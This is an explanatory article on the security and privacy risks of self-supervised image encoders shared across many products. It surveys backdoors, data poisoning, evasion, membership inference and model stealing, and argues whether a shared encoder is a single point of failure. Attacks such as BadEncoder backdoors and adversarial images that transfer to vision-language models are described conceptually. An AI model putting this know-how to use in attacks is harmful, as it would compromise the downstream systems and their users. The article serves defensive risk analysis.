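# Security and privacy risks of self-supervised encoders shared by many downstream tasks

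## How one pre-trained encoder comes to serve many tasks

A self-supervised encoder is a neural network trained on unlabelled data to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Similar inputs get similar embeddings. Two photographs of stop signs, one taken on a sunny noon and the other on a rainy evening, become nearby points in a space of perhaps a thousand dimensions, while a chest X-ray becomes a point farther away. A developer who wants to recognise stop signs can work with the embeddings instead of the pixels, which takes far fewer labelled examples than training a network from scratch. Developers of quite different products therefore often start from the same encoder, and each such use is called a *downstream task*.

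Cost also encourages sharing an encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's CLIP encoders, reports that one of the models took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. Few hospitals or carmakers would pay for that. In practice, according to *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), a large company trains the encoder once and many customers build on it. Jia and colleagues compare the encoder to an operating system and argue that a flaw in it is a single point of failure for everything built on it. How far that holds depends a good deal on how each customer uses the encoder.

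An imaginary company trains one image encoder, with a matching text encoder, on pictures and captions from the web. It publishes the weights and sells embeddings over the internet. A carmaker uses the encoder in a traffic-sign reader, a hospital uses it in a classifier for disease in chest X-rays, and a photo library uses it for image search. None of the three took part in the encoder's original training.

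### Training without labels

Supervised training gives a network images with their correct labels. Self-supervised training instead gives it a task whose answers come from the data itself. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method developed at Google in which the network learns to tell which two pictures came from the same photograph.

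Each training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of $N$ photographs and make two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. That gives $2N$ copies.
2. Pass every copy through the encoder $f$, which outputs an embedding $h$.
3. Pass every $h$ through a small extra network, the projection head $g$, which outputs a shorter vector $z$.
4. Adjust the weights of $f$ and $g$ so that the $z$ of each copy moves towards the $z$ of its twin and away from all the others.

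The choice of alterations affects what the network learns. Two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, so a network trained with cropping alone can match them by colour and learn little about what the picture shows. Chen and colleagues suspected that networks were taking this shortcut, and found that adding colour distortion made the embeddings much more useful.

The *contrastive loss* measures how badly the network does at the puzzle. For copy $i$ with twin $j$ it is

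$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The numerator is the score of the true twin. The denominator is the sum of the scores of every copy in the batch except $i$ itself, including the twin, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability the network assigns to the right match. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability.

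A batch of two photographs yields four copies, so copy $i$ has one twin and two strangers. If its similarity is 0.9 to the twin and 0.1 and 0.0 to the strangers, and $\tau = 0.5$, the three scores are $e^{1.8} = 6.05$, $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ and $e^{0} = 1.00$. The twin's share is $6.05/8.27 = 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the first stranger had a similarity of 0.8 instead, the twin's share would fall to 0.50, the loss would rise to about 0.69, and training would push that stranger away. With $\tau = 0.1$, the original similarities would give a loss below 0.001, because a low temperature exaggerates the twin's lead. In practice, an intermediate temperature works best. In one test by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was 59.7% at a temperature of 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1 and 58.0% at 1.

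Real batches are much larger. With 8,192 photographs, each copy has one twin among 16,382 strangers.

When training ends, the developers throw away the projection head and keep the encoder. Classification is more than ten percentage points more accurate from the embedding $h$ than from the head's output $z$, seemingly because the head $g$ discards information. In a variant that also rotated the training images, Chen and colleagues could recover the rotation from $h$ 67.6% of the time but from $z$ only 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The embedding that customers receive therefore still carries details of the input that the loss did not require the network to keep.

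CLIP applies a similar training task to images paired with text. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of an image and its accompanying text from public web sources, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For each batch of $N$ pairs, the task is to identify which of the $N \times N$ possible combinations really occurred. Minimizing the loss raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones, both from image to text and from text to image. The two encoders thus learn a single space in which a photograph of a stop sign lies close to the words "stop sign". Researchers disagree about whether this counts as self-supervised, since a caption is a loose sort of label, but the security literature generally includes it because nobody annotates the pairs for the purpose.

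In *masked prediction*, an encoder learns by filling in missing parts of its input. BERT, a text encoder from 2018, learned by predicting hidden words. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to images by hiding about 75% of the patches in each picture. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a lightweight decoder tries to rebuild the missing pixels from the encoder's output. The proportion of hidden patches is high to keep the task from being trivial.

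### Which encoders people build on in 2026

Current image encoders mostly descend from these methods, and several mix them. Meta's DINOv3 learns from images without captions. Its training, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), combines a loss on whole images with a masked loss on patches, in which the network predicts internal representations of the hidden patches instead of their pixels. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts, used automatic clustering to reduce these to 1,689 million, and added existing public collections and images resembling chosen seed datasets. The clustering ran on embeddings from DINOv2, the previous generation, so the newer encoder's training data depended partly on the older encoder. The full model has 6.7 billion parameters, but most users will use one of the smaller models that Siméoni and colleagues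 trained to imitate it.

SigLIP2 from Google and MetaCLIP 2 from Meta continue CLIP's approach of training on captioned images. SigLIP2 scores each image-text pair independently, according to *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026), whereas CLIP scores each pair relative to others in the same batch. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that SigLIP2 also uses masked prediction and self-distillation, in which a network learns from a version of itself.

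Many language models that accept images now use these encoders to process them. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, paired 70 encoder configurations with each of three small language models and tested all 210 combinations. SigLIP2 did best with two of the language models and MetaCLIP 2 with the third. OpenAI's original CLIP, by then five years old, still placed 25th of the 210 when paired with one of the language models. The rankings measure quality, not how widely each encoder is used, but CLIP's result suggests that an encoder could stay in use for years. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends an encoder based on SigLIP2 from images to video and sound with a single set of weights.

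### Four ways of building on an encoder

The simplest way to use an encoder for a new task is to leave it frozen and train a small *head* that maps embeddings to labels. Together, the encoder and head are called the *downstream classifier*. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports frozen-encoder experiments that added a head of about 2.1 million parameters to the largest DINOv3, so roughly one weight in 3,200 was trained on the medical task. The head can also be very large. In their tests, Yang and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen and trained the language model that received its output. The carmaker in the running example also keeps the encoder frozen, though it downloads the weights and can inspect all of them.

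*Zero-shot classification* needs no labelled images, but it needs a text encoder trained alongside the image encoder. The builder writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and embeds the phrases. A new image gets the class whose phrase embedding is closest to its own. The builder uses the same image-encoder weights as the carmaker and changes only the phrases. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. It was weak on German traffic signs and on tumours in lymph-node tissue, so the carmaker and the hospital have good reason to collect labels.

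*Full fine-tuning* continues training on the downstream task and updates every weight of the encoder. (Some papers, including the one by Jia and colleagues, also use "fine-tuning" for training a head on a frozen encoder.) The gain over a frozen encoder varies a lot. For SimCLR, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on a set of car models from 60.0% to 92.1%, but on a set of textures it lowered accuracy slightly, from 78.9% to 77.8%. A network with no pre-training reached 91.3% on the cars, so the pre-trained encoder had contributed almost nothing there. On a set of common objects, that network reached only 72.5%, while the fine-tuned encoder reached 94.1%. Measured by accuracy, the encoder's contribution to a fine-tuned product therefore differs from task to task.

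Partial fine-tuning, which updates some layers or adds small trainable modules, falls between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* that it has become the more practical choice as models have grown. For example, *RootQuantV2* (2026), a system that measures plant roots in underground photographs, adds small trained adapters to a frozen DINOv3. Unfreezing the encoder's top blocks brought no improvement. Siméoni and colleagues also report that a frozen DINOv3 beat specialised fine-tuned systems at detecting objects. Better encoders seem to weaken the case for changing their weights, but many builders still change them. The hospital in the running example, for instance, fine-tunes all the weights on its own X-rays, and can inspect both the encoder it received and the fine-tuned one.

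The last arrangement is *encoder as a service*, in which the provider keeps the encoder on its own servers and returns an embedding for each input the client sends. The photo library buys this service. It stores an embedding of every picture in its collection and answers each search by embedding the query and returning the pictures with the nearest embeddings. The library can't see or change the encoder's weights, and it can't be sure that today's encoder is the one it tested last month. If the provider switches to a new model, the stored embeddings generally won't be comparable with new ones, and the library must embed its whole collection again. The provider also sees every picture the library sends.

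### Where an attacker can stand

Attacks on an encoder differ first in what the attacker can see. *White-box access* means having the model's weights. *Black-box access* means sending inputs and observing outputs, which may be whole embeddings or just a final label. An embedding of several thousand numbers reveals much more about the encoder than a label such as "stop". Definitions vary a little. In their survey, Yang and colleagues also count knowledge of the training data and method as part of white-box access.

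The attacker with the least access can only put data on the web. Encoder developers collect billions of images from public pages, so anyone with an account on the right platform can try to place something in the *pre-training data*. This attacker can't see the encoder's weights or be sure that a particular image will be used. DINOv3's clustering step kept about one image in ten, and Radford and colleagues took at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each of their 500,000 search queries.

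A provider, by contrast, has full control of the weights, as does a republisher who alters a clean encoder and offers the copy for download. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers both as possible sources of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. It also notes that the attack reaches only customers who take an encoder from an untrusted source. The carmaker that downloads from the original company avoids the republisher's backdoor, but the company itself could still have planted one.

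A client of the service has the same black-box access as the photo library and can buy as many embeddings as its budget allows. The provider may find it hard to tell the two apart.

Another attacker only sends inputs to a finished product, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign that the carmaker's cameras will pass. This attacker may never see an output, but if the carmaker built on published weights, they can download the same encoder and test attacks on it, with white-box access to nearly everything in the product except the head. Attackers can also hold two positions at once or work in pairs. For example, a backdoor that a republisher has placed does nothing until someone presents an input containing the right pattern.

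## Sorting the risks by confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties a system loses. *Confidentiality* means nobody obtains information without permission. *Integrity* means nobody alters information without permission. *Availability* means authorized users can use the system when they need it. A thief who copies a bank's customer list breaches confidentiality, a clerk who rewrites a balance without permission breaches integrity, and someone who floods the bank's website with requests until it stops responding breaches availability.

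Jia and colleagues apply confidentiality, integrity and availability to encoders. Confidentiality means keeping the pre-training data and the encoder secret. The data may include private records, and the provider may also consider the collection a trade secret. The encoder here includes its weights, design choices and training settings. Integrity means protecting against tampering with the pre-training data, the weights and the outputs, whether embeddings or final labels. Availability means timely access to a working encoder, and Jia and colleagues also include attacks that make an encoder take longer to train.

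A provider's confidentiality risks depend on what it has already made public. The company in the running example publishes its weights, so they are no longer secret, but it may still want to hide which photographs it used, or the learning rate and image alterations it chose after expensive trials. A provider that sells only embeddings must also protect its weights.

### The ten problems

Six of the ten problems concern confidentiality, four involving the pre-training data and two the encoder. Three concern integrity. Jia and colleagues distinguish these three by when the attacker acts. A poisoning attack interferes with training, an evasion attack alters an input to the finished model, and a backdoor attack requires both. The last problem, resource depletion, concerns availability.

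In the table, "use" means any time after pre-training when someone sends the encoder an input. The last column lists the gaps noted in the chapter.

| Problem | Asset attacked | Attacker's position | Stage | Unexplored at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data auditing | Pre-training data | A data owner who tests the encoder, and who may mark images before posting them | Use; any marking comes before training | Methods with a formal statistical guarantee |
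| Membership inference | Pre-training data | Anyone who can obtain embeddings | Use | Defences that work for image encoders |
| Reconstruction | Pre-training data | Black-box or white-box access | Use | Attacks on image encoders and on graph encoders, which embed networks of linked items |
| Attribute and property inference | Sensitive facts about one sample, or about the pre-training data as a whole | Black-box or white-box access | Use | Further study of both attacks |
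| Hyperparameter stealing | The encoder's design and training settings | A client of the service | Use | The attack and its defences |
| Parameter stealing | The encoder's weights | A client of the service | Use | The attack and its defences |
| Backdoors | Weights and outputs | Someone who alters the weights or poisons the data, and someone who presents the trigger | Training and use | Attacks on graph encoders; defences that work for encoders |
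| Poisoning | Pre-training data or training process, and through them the outputs | Someone who posts data on the web or interferes with training | Training | Untargeted attacks; targeted attacks on data without captions; defences |
| Evasion | Outputs | Someone who sends or alters inputs | Use | Stronger adversarial training; encoders with provable robustness |
| Resource depletion | Timely access and computing time | Someone who posts data on the web, or who sends inputs | Training or use | No gap named, but the chapter cites only attacks on classifiers |

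The evidence for the ten entries varied. Researchers had already shown membership inference and backdoors on image encoders. The entries for both kinds of stealing and for resource depletion were closer to forecasts, because Jia and colleagues cited attacks on other kinds of model and argued that attackers could try the same on encoders.

The last column is also partly out of date. The chapter by Jia and colleagues was published in December 2023, but it cites web pages accessed in August 2021, so the research gaps it reports are probably those of 2021. For example, it describes parameter stealing as unstudied for self-supervised encoders, but the 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues lists two methods for copying an image encoder by querying it.

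### Hard cases

Untargeted poisoning makes an encoder worse in general instead of planting one chosen error. The attacker tampers with the pre-training data, which breaches integrity, and Jia and colleagues define the attack under that heading. They also count it under availability, because people stop using an encoder that no longer works well.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts this kind of attack under availability in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spam filters. Researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail, and people switch off a filter that does this often enough.

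Poisoning that causes a large drop in accuracy is probably better classed as an availability problem, and poisoning that causes a small drop as an integrity problem. If poisoning cut the accuracy of the carmaker's sign reader from 95% to 40%, a routine test would reveal it and the carmaker would have to do without the encoder. If accuracy fell to 93%, the carmaker might never notice, and would ship a slightly worse sign reader. Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary performance measures usually reveal availability poisoning because it causes a large drop.

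Evasion doesn't fit well under "alteration without permission", because someone who puts a sticker on a road sign makes the output wrong without altering the training data or the weights. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants, which covers the sticker. The definition also covers a provider that plants a backdoor in its own encoder, as long as the intended objectives are the customer's. The provider is allowed to change its own weights, so "alteration without permission" hardly describes that act.

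Membership inference and data auditing can use the same calculation to test whether a particular item was in the pre-training data. Suppose a hospital pre-trains an encoder on scans from patients with a rare disease. Anyone who learns that a neighbour's scan was in the data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues mention a medical study of this kind as a case where membership alone is sensitive. An artist could run the same test on the company's encoder with a painting she had already posted publicly online, to find out whether the company used it without asking her.

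The artist's audit overrides the company's wish to keep its data collection confidential, so whether it counts as an attack depends on whose claim to the information one accepts. Jia and colleagues mention both interests, and on the individual's side they point to data protection law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They add that audits can also check whether a provider has deleted someone's data after a request.

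An audit needs a higher standard of proof than an attack. The neighbour can do harm with a guess that is merely better than chance. The artist wants to accuse a company, so she needs a test with a known rate of false alarms. Jia and colleagues say that the membership test they describe offers no such guarantee. But she can put a carefully designed mark in her pictures before she posts them and test for its effects later, which the neighbour usually can't do. A provider that defends its encoder against membership inference probably also makes audits of unmarked pictures harder.

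None of the ten problems separately covers the pictures that customers send to the encoder. Jia and colleagues define reconstruction as recovering only training samples, but someone who copies the photo library's stored embeddings may be able to infer details about pictures that were never in the pre-training data.

Attribute inference is closer to the library's problem. In one version that Jia and colleagues describe, the attacker trains a classifier to predict a sensitive attribute from a picture's embedding, and the picture need not be a member. They also cite a finding that contrastive learning is more vulnerable to this attack than supervised learning. The list therefore covers part of the library's risk, though recovering one attribute reveals much less than recovering the whole picture.

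### How NIST divides the same ground

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots. They sort attacks on predictive systems into availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises and supply chain attacks. They use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because machine-learning researchers tend to use the word "privacy" for both leaks about training data and theft of the model. Vassilev and colleagues add that cryptographic methods can hide the data during training, but someone with access to the finished model may still be able to extract information about the data.

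Most of the ten problems have a counterpart in this index. Hyperparameter stealing and parameter stealing become a single class, model extraction. Resource depletion appears as energy-latency attacks, although the index has no entry for slowing down a training run. Attribute inference appears in the text but not in the index. Auditing has no class at all. That is reasonable in a list of attacks, but a reader of the index alone wouldn't learn that membership tests have a legitimate use. (The web page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports an error on the page where the index begins, which NIST plans to correct, so single entries may change.)

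Poisoning has many more entries in the NIST index, and some appear under more than one heading. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies training examples but cannot choose their labels, is listed under both availability and integrity. Model poisoning, or tampering with the model directly, has separate codes for availability, integrity and the supply chain. Jia and colleagues mention this overlap only in passing.

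Not all of these distinctions apply to encoders. SimCLR trains on unlabeled photographs, so poisoners can't be divided into those who control the labels and those who don't. A similar distinction applies to CLIP, where captions take the place of labels, and whoever posts a picture can usually write its caption too.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also lists the capabilities an attacker may need: control of training data, the model, test inputs and source code, the ability to send queries, and limits on control of the labels. A builder can check which of these apply to its own system. The carmaker, for instance, can't stop strangers from altering the inputs to its cameras, but it can choose where it downloads its weights. None of the six capabilities covers an attacker who has copied a database of stored embeddings. The index has a class for leaks from user interactions, but only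 in the half on generative AI.

An encoder doesn't fit neatly into either the predictive or the generative category, because it returns a vector that both kinds of system can use. The same image encoder could feed the carmaker's classifier and a language model that describes photographs. In the index, only the supply chain heading accounts for one organisation's model ending up inside another's product, and model poisoning is the only class under it. NIST has been giving the subject more space. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the 2025 edition gave data poisoning and model poisoning separate subsections in the supply chain material on generative AI because third-party models are widely used.

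### Sorting by what the attacker changes

Yang and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker changes rather than by confidentiality, integrity and availability. In a No-Change attack, the attacker queries a model as an ordinary client would, to copy it or infer its training data. An Input-Change attack alters the model's inputs, and a Model-Change attack alters the model itself.

This scheme helps defenders see where they might find evidence of an attack. A No-Change attack leaves the model as it was, so the provider can't detect it afterwards and has to take precautions beforehand. If an attack alters inputs, a filter can look for how they differ from ordinary ones. If it changes the model, anyone who holds the weights can inspect them, but Yang and colleagues point out that a simple comparison of weights can't distinguish an attack from harmless fine-tuning.

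The scheme does not distinguish attacks by who is harmed. Copying a company's encoder and revealing that a patient's data was used to train it are both No-Change attacks, although they harm different people, who want different remedies. The scheme also separates attacks that have the same goal. Membership inference is a No-Change attack when the attacker compares embeddings, but an Input-Change attack when the attacker writes prompts that lead a language model to complete text it has memorised.

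Data poisoning fits badly too. Yang and colleagues put it under Model-Change, but they describe attackers in that class as having white-box access, which a poisoner lacks. They don't list resource depletion as an attack, though an input designed to slow a model down would fit under Input-Change.

They do separate pre-training from fine-tuning, which Jia and colleagues and NIST mostly treat together as training. The difference matters a lot for a shared encoder, because tampering with the hospital's labelled X-rays affects one product, while tampering with the company's web photographs may affect the carmaker and the photo library as well.

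Sorting risks by type of model can obscure the fact that different types may share an encoder. *Safety at Scale*, a September 2025 survey by Ma, Gao and colleagues, has separate chapters on vision models, models pre-trained on images and text together, and language models that accept images. This arrangement suits a builder who wants to know the risks of one kind of model. But CLIP's image encoder can be used alone, with its text encoder or inside a language model, so a flaw in it could concern readers of all three chapters.

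## What makes a shared encoder a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure brings down everything that relies on it. When Jia and colleagues apply the phrase to encoders, they rely on three premises:

1. Many systems depend on the same encoder.
2. A flaw in the encoder passes to the systems built on it.
3. The builders of those systems can neither see the flaw nor correct it.

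If all three are true, one fault can harm many systems at once. Each is true of some encoders and some ways of building on them, but much less true of others.

### How many systems depend on one encoder

The best public figures come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Raw counts are misleading because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody then uses. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cited one such raw count, 24 million downloads of the text encoder BERT in one month, as early evidence of dependence. Longpre and colleagues instead counted at most one download per user per day, and their rankings excluded downloads of any model more than a year old. On that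 measure, BERT has 2.9% of all downloads and OpenAI's larger CLIP encoder has 2.1%.

The 2.1% is probably an underestimate, because the one-year limit also excludes downloads of older encoders that are still in use. If the carmaker downloaded the 2021 CLIP encoder in 2024, that download wouldn't count. Among models added between August 2024 and August 2025, a converted copy of a smaller CLIP encoder accounted for 0.8% of downloads, so people were still using CLIP four years after its release.

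The trend is less clear. Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022, and their share then fell sharply. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, but mainly because of Chinese language models. Among the most popular models, those that only embed images fell from 14.8% of downloads in 2023 to 6.6% in 2025. Some of that fall may be because language models that accept images usually include an image encoder in the same files, and the download counts towards the language model.

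*Exploring The Visual Feature Space for Multimodal Neural Decoding* (2025) describes CLIP as one of the most popular encoders inside such models. In the 2026 ranking by Yang and colleagues, four different SigLIP2 encoders shared the first six places, so builders who choose by accuracy will tend to pick the same family. But a flaw in the weights of one SigLIP2 encoder need not be present in the others, unless it came from training data they share.

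*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees, each rooted in a base model. Someone who finds a flaw in an encoder can use such a tree to look up the published models derived from it. The carmaker's sign reader wouldn't be there, because the carmaker never published it. Overall, the evidence suggests that builders depend on a few families of encoders rather than on a single one.

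### How a flaw passes to downstream systems

For a frozen encoder, part of the argument is simple mathematics. Let $f$ be the encoder and $h$ a head, so that the product's output for an input $x$ is $h(f(x))$. Suppose an attacker alters a picture $x$ into $x'$ so that its embedding equals that of some other picture $y$. Then

$$f(x') = f(y) \quad \text{implies} \quad h(f(x')) = h(f(y)) \quad \text{for every head } h.$$

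Every product built on the frozen encoder will treat $x'$ as $y$, and no developer can prevent this by training the head differently.

Few flaws affect every head this way. If the alteration moves the embedding only part of the way towards $f(y)$, one head may change its answer while another doesn't. Some flaws also concern only one subject, so if an encoder confuses two kinds of road sign, the carmaker has a problem but the hospital may never notice.

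Experiments on language models that accept images show that weaknesses in the encoder can spread to the whole system. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes its changes to an image using only the vision encoder, not the much larger language model. The altered images still misled several complete models. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that images altered to disturb FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist such changes, lowered the performance of models built on ordinary CLIP by 58.5% on average.

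Adaptation can weaken the link. Bommasani and colleagues studied this with ordinary mistakes instead of attacks. They wanted to know whether systems that share a component fail the same people, and measured it as

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

The denominator is the rate at which the systems would fail together if their mistakes were independent. If two classifiers each misclassify 10% of people, independent mistakes would overlap on 1% of people. If the mistakes actually overlap on 3%, then $H = 3$.

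In their vision test, Bommasani and colleagues built pairs of classifiers, one to detect earrings in photographs of celebrities and the other to detect necklaces. They built some pairs on a frozen CLIP encoder, some by fine-tuning all of CLIP, and some by training the same kind of network from scratch. The frozen encoder gave a higher $H$ than full fine-tuning, which fits the idea that flaws carry over less easily when the weights change. They were surprised that the networks trained from scratch had the highest $H$. They suspect that these networks picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader pre-training helped the others avoid. If so, sharing a good encoder can make joint failures less common.

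They also adapted a text encoder, RoBERTa, to four tasks. This time the frozen encoder had the highest $H$, though this test included no networks trained from scratch. A method that changed only 0.08% of the encoder's weights scored about as low as full fine-tuning, so the number of changed weights is a poor predictor of how much a product inherits. These results for ordinary mistakes may not carry over to deliberate flaws, because someone who plants a backdoor can try to design it to survive fine-tuning.

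### What builders can see and correct

The photo library fits the third premise best, since it only receives embeddings. The carmaker and the hospital hold the weights, but nobody can find a hidden flaw by reading hundreds of millions of numbers. Access to the training data would let them search it for suspicious items. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but about 39% in 2025. These figures cover every type of model, so they may exaggerate the change for encoders.

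Builders can correct a flaw in the encoder more easily than they can detect it. The carmaker can switch to another encoder and train a new head, which takes fairly little compute. The hospital can fine-tune again from a different starting point, and the library can change provider. Builders who hold the weights can also try methods for removing backdoors. But builders will only try these remedies if they suspect the encoder, and a flaw that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged gives them little reason to.

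### One hundred systems with a 1% risk

Suppose 100 systems each have a 1% chance of failing this year. Their faults could be independent, or the only possible fault could be in an encoder they all share, in which case it would bring down all 100.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one system fails | 63% | 1% |
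| Chance that ten or more fail | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | $10^{-200}$ | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | About 1 | About 10 |

The expected number is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ in both cases, because expected values add whether or not the faults are linked. The 63% is $1 - 0.99^{100}$. Sharing therefore makes failures rarer but larger, with the same average.

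Whether simultaneous failures are worse than the same number of separate ones depends on how the harm adds up. If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, the average harm is the same either way. But if a hospital sends doubtful X-rays to a second hospital for another opinion, and both use the same encoder, the second opinion fails when it's needed. A hundred simultaneous failures may also overwhelm the people who could repair them.

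These numbers depend on the second premise. If 40 of the 100 builders remove the flaw by fine-tuning, a shared fault makes 60 systems fail, and the expected number of failures falls to 0.6.

The example also assumes that sharing leaves the 1% risk unchanged, which is doubtful. An attacker who can reach 100 products through one encoder has a reason to work harder on it. If this raised the risk to 3%, the expected number of failures would be 3. But the encoder's provider can probably afford more testing than any single builder. If testing cut the risk to 0.2%, the expected number would be 0.2, though any failure would still affect all 100 systems. Whether sharing is a good idea depends largely on which effect is bigger.

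### Transfer, monoculture and compromised downloads

Systems can fail together for reasons other than a flaw in a shared encoder, and then repairing the encoder may not help.

A picture altered to fool one model sometimes also fools a separately trained model, an effect called *transfer*. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to prepare attacks on models that have no connection to it, so repairing CLIP would not protect them. If one picture fools two products with the same encoder, that alone doesn't show that the encoder is to blame. An experimenter should also test the picture on products with other encoders.

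The 58.5% fall in *VEAttack* involves both common ancestry and transfer, because FARE descends from CLIP but has different weights. The transfer was one-sided, since images made to attack ordinary CLIP had little effect on the hardened encoders. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) likewise studies alterations that transfer among CLIP encoders and to the language models that use them.

*Algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when the algorithm has no fault and nobody attacks it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of hiring. Two firms choose from one pool of candidates in a random order, and each hires the best remaining candidate on its ranked list. Each firm gets its list from either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the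 second firm must take a lower name on the same list, whereas its own evaluator would provide an independent judgement that might correct a mistake in the first list. The paper proves that, for any level of human accuracy, there can be a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two would make better hires in total if both used human evaluators. The proof assumes that independent judgements are worth having and that a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.

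Monoculture may do less harm than this suggests. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point to a later proof that firms achieve at least half of the best possible total when they can choose their own sources of information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in hiring markets like the one it models.

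Critics also worry that monoculture shuts the same people out of every job, a concern that Bommasani and others raised about widely shared models in a 2021 report. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms the firms use. This reply doesn't apply to a faulty encoder, because road signs don't compete for a fixed number of correct readings, and a shared fault can raise the total number of errors. The two problems also differ in scope, since monoculture concerns many parties making the same type of decision, while one encoder can serve both a sign reader and an X-ray classifier.

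An attacker who takes over a *distribution channel*, such as an account that publishes models, can replace files that many builders download. The original encoder stays clean, and builders who downloaded it earlier or elsewhere are unaffected. One channel can carry many unrelated models. Longpre and colleagues found that groups such as lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, which convert other developers' models into convenient formats, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A break-in at such a group could affect more builders than a flaw in any one encoder, but the publisher could fix the problem by restoring the correct files and telling builders to replace their copies.

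### How sharing also concentrates defence

A shared encoder can spread improvements as well as flaws to the models that use it. In *VEAttack*, replacing ordinary CLIP with a hardened encoder made the language models built on it significantly more resistant to attack. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that, in hiring, discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm than when they result from many interacting algorithms.

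*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence. Defences with mathematical guarantees usually lower accuracy a lot, and the paper tests whether an encoder reduces that loss. It compares a simple linear classifier working on pixels, a deep network trained from scratch, and OpenAI's CLIP image encoder with a one-layer head on three standard sets of labelled images. The smallest set, STL10, has 5,000 training images in ten classes.

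*Bagging* protects against poisoned training examples. The builder trains 1,000 classifiers, each on a small random sample of the labelled data, and takes a majority vote. A few poisoned examples reach only some of the samples, so they can't overturn a clear majority. Liu and colleagues used the vote to calculate how many examples an attacker could add, delete or change without altering the answer. An encoder makes the majorities larger because it lets a head learn well from a small sample.

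*Randomized smoothing* protects against altered inputs. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p > 0.5$ of noisy copies receives that label, no alteration smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is its straight-line distance in pixel space. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% guarantees 1.16.

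*Differentially private* training limits how much any one training example can affect the finished classifier. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example, and any set $S$ of possible classifiers, the training method $A$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

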